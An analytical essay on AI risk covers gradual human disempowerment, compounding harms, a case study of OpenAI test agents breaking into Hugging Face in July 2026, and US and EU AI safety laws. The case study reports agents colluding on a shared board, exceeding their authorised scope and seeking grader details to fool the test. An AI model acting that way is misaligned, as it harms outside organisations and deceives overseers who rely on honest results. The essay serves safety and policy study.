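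Workers have less leverage over a government that depends less on their taxes. For example, if workers pay 80% of a government's taxes and half of them go on strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies pay 90% and workers only 10%, the government loses 5% and can wait for the strike to end.

Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to keep it in another. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise at a time when strikes no longer do much economic damage. A government under less pressure from citizens might in turn do less to protect their jobs. The process could end in human extinction, since people need land, food and energy, and a more productive machine economy could put those resources to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues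 say that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

People can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners, for example, keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw their own later, so the treatment of pensioners may not show how a state would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

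### Slow damage before a sudden collapse

In gradual disempowerment, institutions can work smoothly while people lose control of them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a path on which they break down. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers:

- *Decisive risk*: an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal.
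- *Accumulative risk*: a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, while governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because governments are too distracted and distrustful to coordinate.

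Malicious actors and collective failure both contribute to the catastrophe in this story. Somebody presumably intended the blackout, but a more resilient society might have restored the power and carried on. Arresting the attackers in time would have prevented the disaster that day, but the world would have remained just as fragile.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She argues that modern societies are far more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

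### Harms that combine, and people who react

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could add up to more than their sum. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has insatiable goals. Even so, he argues, AI could weaken society's general ability to respond to problems:

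- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people who can shield themselves from the harm would have less reason to act against it.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

Suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a year, and AI causes three kinds of harm of 6 units each. Any one alone would leave no lasting damage. Together they cause 18 units a year, so 8 remain after the first year. The total in later years depends on whether unrepaired damage weakens or strengthens the society's ability to make repairs. In the middle column of the table, every 4 units left over reduce the next year's repairs by 1 unit. In the right-hand column, they increase repairs by 1 unit, because people see the damage and put more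 effort into fixing it.

| End of year | Damage left if it weakens repair | Damage left if it strengthens repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 46.1 | 21.9 |

With identical harms, the society can repair nothing from the fifth year on if damage weakens repair. If damage strengthens repair instead, the total levels off at 32, which is unpleasant but stable.

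In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for considering only feedback that makes the danger worse, and for picturing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they treat technology as a force that shapes society but that society cannot redirect. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

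This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account resistance does not help because governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička also does not claim that public reactions will be calming. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

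The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the simpler point that people could deal with these problems as they emerge. In the worse case in the table, they would have to act quickly. After one year, the society can still repair 8 units, so removing two of the three harms would let it recover. After two years, it can repair only 5.5 units, which is less than even a single remaining harm of 6.

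OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked another company, which suggests that institutions respond to visible incidents, but a slow transfer of decisions to AI might never produce one. Bales claims only that a combined crisis is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and he deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help society cope.

### Owners, voters and obedient AI systems

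Another objection is that AI systems have owners. If the systems do what their owners want, people could live on the profits, let AI invest for them and vote for governments that tax the largest fortunes. They could also ask an AI adviser how to keep their influence, and get an honest answer.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that investments and tax revenue are only as secure as the state that protects them. Unlike a worker, someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn back what they lose. People would therefore depend more on the state just as the state came to depend less on them.

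The co-authors also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. That has become less true since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Critics noted that rules that keep ordinary people from investing would concentrate wealth among other people and would not by themselves give any to AI systems.

A further reply is that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although he no longer decides what it collects. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and a later king was overthrown. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing.

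*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* considers a more favourable case, in which people can shut down even very powerful AI systems, and the systems do at least roughly what their users intend and generally do not seek power for themselves. The essay argues that people could still lose their influence permanently. An off-switch protects only people whose interests matter to whoever controls it. Even those in control may hesitate to use it if doing so would bankrupt their company or leave a city without water.

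A different criticism accepts that people could lose control but denies that this is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the scenario depend either on AI systems that do not do as people intend or on a few people gaining extreme power. The essay estimates that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe of either kind, but this is a guess, and the size of the risk depends on how likely those catastrophes are. If the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals were 10%, the chance of gradual disempowerment would be 1%, which is still high for a permanent loss.

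Kulveit answers that "doing as people intend" is ambiguous when the user is an institution. A government's AI systems might be loyal to the state as a whole, in which case officials would approve whatever the systems proposed and no person would hold much real power. Or the systems might be loyal to the president. That would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. The critics ask why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people, and why politicians would not notice the change coming and correct it.

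The production web fits the critics' description fairly well, since its companies had learned the wrong aims. The argument about taxes and strikes does not require a faulty AI system, because a system that raises revenue for a finance ministry as intended could still make the ministry less dependent on voters. The difference matters for prevention because developers can test and retrain a model that has the wrong aims, but that would not change the incentives of an institution that no longer needs people.

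In the same essay, Bales also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad. People are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and well-designed AI might govern better, in which case refusing to let it could be a serious mistake. Bales gives two reasons to doubt that it would govern better. Many systems would compete on behalf of narrow groups, and they might work best with easily measured targets such as economic output, at the expense of harder-to-measure ones such as well-being. If the results were bad, a country or company that took its decisions back would risk falling behind those that did not. The prospect of better decisions therefore supports a reversible handover more strongly than an irreversible one.

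### Early signs and their limits

Researchers have no direct measure of human influence, so they have to use indirect ones. One useful measure is the employment of young workers in jobs that AI can do, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff. But a fall in this measure would not prove that people were losing economic power. Bales notes that automation can also raise demand for the remaining work and create new kinds of jobs, and that unemployment may rise temporarily because people need time to learn new skills. The share of national income that goes to wages would be a closer measure of whether the economy still needs human work.

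AI research is an early example of work that relies heavily on AI. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, but this finding does not show who is in charge. Anthropic's managers could evidently still delay a training run.

For the state, a useful measure would be how closely officials examine what AI systems propose. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is one example, if Anthropic is right that the Chinese state sponsored it. The operators took minutes to approve work that had taken the AI hours. A short review can still give people real control, and these operators had chosen the targets themselves. The rate at which officials reject a system's proposals would be more informative, though a rate near zero could mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them.

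On cultural influence, Bales reports that by early 2025 language models wrote text roughly as persuasive as people's. Newer models are probably more persuasive. But he adds that disinformation campaigns plausibly had little effect on elections up to then, so persuasiveness in an experiment is a poor guide to influence over a country.

None of these measures has an agreed danger level. They also cover different things, so a government could conclude from steady wages that there was no problem while its own officials stopped checking the software they used.

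### Why a chain of probabilities does not fit

Chin sketches a path that resembles a risk chain, in which companies widely adopt capable AI, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need and lose their autonomy. He does not attach probabilities to the steps, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate them as analysts do for a biological attack.

The formula for expected harm does not fit this case, because it requires a number of attempts and stages that either succeed or fail. Here nobody is trying to cause harm, and institutions hand over decisions gradually, so people could lose control without losing it in any particular year. If institutions handed over 5% of the remaining decisions every year, people would still make about half of all decisions after 14 years and about a tenth after 45.

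The stages also have no fixed order. Automation might weaken workers' political influence, and a government under less pressure might then relax the rules that had slowed automation. A probability conditional on "the earlier stages" has no clear meaning if each stage keeps changing the others. Defenders also have no essential step to block. Chin observes that most people want the starting point, AI that is good at many tasks, so prevention has to focus on how society uses AI and whether people's needs are still met.

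An analyst could still multiply the probabilities of a few broad claims, for instance that AI will be able to do most work, that institutions will let it, and that people will fail to respond in time. The product would summarise the analyst's beliefs but not show where to intervene.

Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how the harms strengthen or weaken one another over time, as the example of damage and repair does on a tiny scale. The simulations would need real data, because the result can depend entirely on whether damage weakens or strengthens the response, and nobody has measured that for AI. She also proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect risks to the whole system. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which signs would warn that a collapse was near.

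Monitoring of this kind depends on records. Stock exchanges log every trade, but a ministry may keep no record of which decisions its software made and which an official changed. Critch and Russell compare the problem to lead in food, which damages people's mental health too slowly for anyone to notice at a single meal. The United States controls such dangers by testing food and drugs and requiring shops and pharmacies to keep legible records. When they wrote in 2023, the country had no regulator with similar reach for algorithms.

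## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: harm that no person intended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack anyone. The attack left more than a thousand transcripts in which the agents wrote down their reasoning, whereas institutions that hand decisions to software may leave few records of how people lost control. As far as anyone knows, no person wanted the harm, so the case does not belong to the malicious-actor pathway. It also fits collective failure poorly, because OpenAI could have prevented it alone.

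The fullest outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

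### An impossible test and a shared message board

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a hidden piece of text, the *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

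Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended weakness is useless to an attacker in 30% to 40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and began to leave them messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

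Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held the flags back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check their transcripts for the intended method. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data about how this grader worked so that they could fool it.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that information about the grader mattered more. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and for about 60 it was the main motive. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures come from an AI analysis that the investigators had no time to check in detail.

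The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

### Discovery and damage

Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the message board stopped running, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not yet know whose agents they were and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

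On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, its staff found that the agents had collected credentials Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

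The attack was serious for the two companies but far from a catastrophe. It is more useful as a test of how to classify harm when the immediate attackers are not people.

### Who intended harm

Neither OpenAI nor any of its staff appears to have wanted an attack. OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Record that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He spoke before anyone had published a detailed investigation, but the later reports support his view.

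OpenAI staff did make decisions that contributed to the attack. They trained the research model to persist, and in a training run that contributed to the model, agents cheated in increasingly complex ways and were rewarded for it. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards during the test to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but OpenAI could still have used the monitors it already had for reading agents' reasoning, since a monitor can raise an alarm without changing the test. It did not run them on ExploitGym. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

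Intent is harder to judge in the agents. Saying that an agent "wanted" something is shorthand for what it wrote in its reasoning and how it then behaved, and written reasoning can omit some of what drives a model. Still, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. A few agents refused to take part. One kept its stolen access but decided not to restart or delete servers. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person.

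Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

The agents were a little like a student who breaks into a school office to find out how the teacher marks an exam, but does not want to hurt the school. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Under the AI Risk Repository's definitions, the harm would probably still be coded as intentional and caused by an AI, because any expected outcome of pursuing a goal counts as intentional. But the agents were trying to get a passing score rather than to cause serious harm, so they do not fit the malicious-actor pathway.

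The agents behaved differently as a group. Some stopped working on their own tasks, and some risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a third agent's post of "GO", with a six-minute deadline, as permission.

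This resembles a collective failure among the agents, since each could blame the others, although they were cooperating rather than competing. Removing any one of them would probably have made little difference, because they quickly copied one another's discoveries and had set up a separate message board about five hours before the main one. Stopping OpenAI's test, however, would have ended the whole attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one agent's behaviour would sharply reduce the chance of harm. Here the answer is probably no for any single AI agent, but yes for OpenAI, which ran them all.

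### Where the attack falls in the grid and the tree

In the grid by Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, the attack looks most like an accident risk, in which a small number of people foresee a harm but fail to prevent it. OpenAI knew that agents might try to reach the internet without permission and had built controls against this. It had not expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack, so that part was closer to an unseen risk.

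The grid classifies a harm as either foreseen or not, but some people at OpenAI knew more than others. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, so the people deciding whether to continue lacked information that others at the company had.

The grid also classifies cases by the number of people involved. If the 700 agents counted as actors, they would still fall far below the grid's boundary between "few" and "many", and their deliberate break-in would put the case under malicious risk. That would mislead anyone choosing a remedy, because work against extremism has no effect on a model stuck on an impossible test.

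The attack's classification in Critch and Russell's decision tree depends on what counts as "the technology". If it is the unreleased research model, OpenAI did not expect it to have a major impact on society, so the attack falls under *bigger than expected*, the type that includes laboratory leaks. If it is OpenAI's advanced models in general, the company expected both a major impact and a substantial risk. It ran ExploitGym partly because it considers hacking by its models dangerous. Since OpenAI did not intend harm, the attack would then fall under *willful indifference*.

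That label is too harsh for a company that had built controls and fixed the flaws it knew about, but "bigger than expected" is too lenient given the warnings. The tree was also designed for society-wide harm, so a small incident can only show which branch a larger one of the same kind might take. Whichever label applies, the tree's questions concern only OpenAI's expectations and aims, so an attack falls on the same branch whether or not the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

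### Other tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic said its Claude models had also breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described further incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

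Several independent parties made the attack on Hugging Face easier without meaning to. The benchmark contained impossible tasks, and software from another company had flaws that nobody knew about. A customer of the cloud company Modal had also left a program open to anyone on the internet, as Modal's technology chief explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

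That alone does not make the attack a collective failure like that of the five firms that skip the same tests, because the lapses were not responses to one another and OpenAI could have prevented the attack despite all of them.

If several companies use the same contractor to build their tests, one mistake can affect them all. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance a year that a faulty test lets agents reach an outside organisation. If they build their tests separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 41%, and the chance that all five have one is one in 100,000. If a single contractor builds every test and its mistakes affect all five companies, both chances are 10%, so years with an incident are less common but every incident involves all five companies.

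If a shared contractor caused the problem, it would be easier to fix, because correcting one supplier would protect every customer. That is almost the opposite of structural risk. The case for collective failure is stronger if companies set up their tests badly because they are all in a hurry. Each would then gain time while outsiders such as Hugging Face bore part of the harm, as in a commons risk. Investigators cannot distinguish these explanations by counting incidents. They would need to know who configured each test, what checks they skipped and why.

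### What "accident" can hide

Willison files his posts about the Hugging Face attack under "accidental-cyberattacks". The machine learning researcher David Krueger objected to this kind of language in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which argues that dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse leaves out the most likely case. He objects that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants a disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" suggests bad luck that nobody could have predicted. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently because they gain from it while others share the danger, and thinks this is the default for any such technology without regulation.

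The warnings at OpenAI give his objection some force. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A comment on the essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* borrows a finer scale from law:

- *intent*: wanting the harm;
- *oblique intent*: knowing that it will follow as a side effect;
- *recklessness*: knowing that it might follow;
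- *negligence*: not knowing, but having good reason to know;
- *accident*: having no reason to know.

OpenAI's position on this scale may have changed as the warnings accumulated. The table's right-hand column is an interpretation of the published facts, not a legal finding.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Apparently nobody had noticed that agents were leaving one another messages | Accident |
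| Late May | One team had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access | Negligence, if the team should have raised the alarm |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop | Recklessness if they saw a danger to outsiders, otherwise perhaps negligence |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, made repairs and let the tests resume | Recklessness if they knew that similar flaws probably remained, otherwise perhaps negligence |

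OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and the responders in July repaired the flaws they had found. But the word "accident" would not distinguish the first row of the table from the last.

Krueger also blames competition, but the attack supports that claim less. OpenAI attributes the attack to agents cheating, persisting at impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals, and to safeguards that did not cover the test. It does not mention pressure from rivals. Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether competition contributed, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response to the incident.

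Several readers of Krueger's essay replied that people do assign blame for accidents. The AI researcher Rohin Shah said that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as though nobody in particular was at fault. In the discussion on LessWrong, Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that Shah's approach encourages people to ask developers to be more careful without changing the incentives that make them careless. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident used the word "accident" and still assigned plenty of blame.

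Replacing the word would create problems too. When someone suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude the warning was about other people. Byrnes also wanted a simple way to tell newcomers that AI could kill people even if nobody who switched it on wanted that. In his experience, many of them assume that any talk of such a disaster is about a villain. Krueger suggested "unintentional", which keeps this distinction without implying that the harm was unforeseeable.

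His objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating two labels as if they covered everything than against asking about intent. A company that ignores a warning and a terrorist who plans a massacre both deserve blame, but stopping them would require different measures.

### "Structural" as a way of looking at risk

Adding "structural" as a third category would not fully solve the problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structural risk primarily as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. For example, a reputation for publishing quickly can lead researchers to release a model that criminals then misuse. The criminals' intent and the researchers' incentives are both causes, so the case need not fit a single category.

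On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Krueger recommends the essay as a primer but also writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. The two positions are compatible only if he means that incentives are an especially important cause of most of the risk. By the essay's account, people can define a category that way as long as they accept that its boundaries will be vague.

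A more useful question is how much changing incentives would reduce the risk, compared with other measures. In the example of five companies that build their tests separately, making one company perfectly safe lowers the yearly chance of an incident from 41% to 34%, while a rule that halves the chance at every company lowers it to 23%. If all five use the same contractor, fixing that contractor's tests lowers the chance from 10% to zero. The best remedy therefore depends on whether the companies share a contractor, even if the agents behave the same way in both cases.

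In a later comment, the essay's lead author went further, calling much of this terminology an unnecessary abstraction and recommending that people simply remember that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them. That is sensible advice for explaining a past event, but people deciding where to spend money still need to know which of these causes they can change, and the labels help with that even if they overlap.

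Deterring or arresting a culprit would have achieved little in the case of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI adopted measures aimed at its own models and staff. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training agents to report impossible tasks instead of looking for a way around them. In a later experiment with ExploitGym, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

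None of this would stop a criminal who deliberately built a similar group of agents, which OpenAI expects to happen. Defenders also need measures that work regardless of the attacker's intent. Hugging Face, for example, locked the agents out a week before it learned whose they were and that no one had intended the attack.

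## What AI laws and company safety frameworks cover

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls, but those controls did not bind any other developer. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to all large developers of the most advanced models, and the European Union has published a code of practice. The state laws deal almost entirely with attackers and with models that act on their own or escape control. The EU code has more scope to address harm that builds up slowly or comes from many parties, but it still applies to each company's models separately.

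### One incident and one developer

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model "will materially contribute to" serious harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise "from a single incident" in which a frontier model does one of three things:

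- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The wording refers to one developer and one model at a time, although the developer does not have to be the only cause of the harm.

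New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement. Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does the same and became law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

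The table applies this shared definition to larger versions of the cases discussed so far, assuming each does enough damage to pass the threshold. No court has ruled on any of these points.

| Larger version of | Does a model do one of the three things? | Is there a single incident? | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biological attack with expert help from a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
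| The attack on Hugging Face | Yes, an unsupervised cyberattack | Probably | Probably |
| The GTG-1002 campaign, turned to sabotage | Doubtful, because people approve each stage | Probably | Doubtful |
| The Flash Crash | No, if the programs trade as instructed | Yes | No |
| The race between developers | No | No | Only an attack or escape that results from it |
| The gradual loss of human influence | No | No | No |

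The definition therefore also leaves out part of the malicious-actor pathway. A cyberattack may fall outside the definition if the attacker closely supervises the AI agent carrying it out. The attacker would still be committing a crime, but it would be unclear whether the developer had to treat that use of its model as a catastrophic risk.

California and New York also do not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a crash that wiped $1 trillion off share prices would count as no property damage at all. In Kasirzadeh's story of a society that weakens for years before a cyberattack cuts off its electricity, only the cyberattack could qualify under these laws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized this kind of policy, which concentrates on the last step before the harm.

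New York's original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require "critical harm" to come from a single incident. The threshold was 100 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damages, where a large developer's model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. If a model carried out 1,000 thefts of $2 million each without supervision, the $2 billion total could arguably have counted under that law. Under the present one, whether it counted would depend on whether a court treated the whole series as one incident, because no single theft comes close to $1 billion. None of the three laws defines "incident". Anterola and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used the legal figure as a benchmark for cybercrime, because estimates of cybercrime losses are yearly totals.

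Even the original New York law would not have covered most collective failures. The harm had to come through one large developer's model, and it had to involve either a weapon or conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it.

### Disclosure without a speed limit

The California, New York and Illinois laws work mainly by making companies publish safety information and report incidents. In California, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If lives are in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states.

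Most of the incidents on the list involve death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so in California a similar attack would probably be reportable only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027 the state must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. These could reveal a fault that several companies share, such as a badly configured test from the same contractor, but only if the resulting incidents are serious enough to report.

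None of the laws limits how fast companies may develop AI. The original version of New York's law would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as focused on transparency and reporting instead. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as in California. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. In the example of the five firms, a charge changed a firm's behaviour only if it exceeded the firm's gain from going ahead.

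The laws could still make a race slightly less dangerous, because California and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives rivals some reason to believe that the developer will keep its commitments. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026.

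Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie the fee to the result. Rivals would learn from the published summary whether the company had kept its promises, which they would need to know for any agreement on the pace of AI development. However, the auditor checks the company's conduct against the law and the company's own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily.

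Lawmakers could later widen the definition of catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must review some definitions in the state's law every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's new oversight office and Illinois's emergency management agency are less restricted, since their regular reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively, must include any changes to the law that they recommend.

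### The EU code and slow harm

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
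- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks from their models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says these include risks to societal well-being, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. EU law sets no minimum number of deaths for a systemic risk and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Chin adds that the code's criteria include whether a risk can compound or cascade and whether people could reverse it. A slow loss of influence over public debate could therefore qualify in Europe but not in California.

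The code is weaker on harm that comes from many sources. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to keep the risks "stemming from their models" at an acceptable level. Suppose a society can absorb 10 units of some slow harm each year, and ten companies' models each add 2. If each company considers 3 units acceptable, all ten pass their own assessments while the total reaches 20. Because no company can work out its share of the 10 units by studying only its own model, someone would have to set a common limit and allot each company 1 unit, or about 0.9 once an eleventh company arrived.

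The chapter also covers models but not the AI systems that other businesses build with them. A developer can test whether its model manipulates people, but it knows much less about how many banks and ministries have stopped checking the software's decisions, or how many use a rival's model for the same work.

### What the companies' own frameworks track

Anterola and colleagues find that the main developers' frameworks track three risks: cyberattacks, biological attacks and the automation of AI research. The cyber and biological thresholds mostly concern help given to someone who wants to do harm. Automated research could worsen other dangers, including loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands, even though it has no single victim or method of attack. It can also speed up the AI race.

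The frameworks differ most on cyberattacks.

| Company and version | What triggers stronger safeguards for cyber risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No formal threshold, though the company still tests for the ability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of important flaws |
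| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

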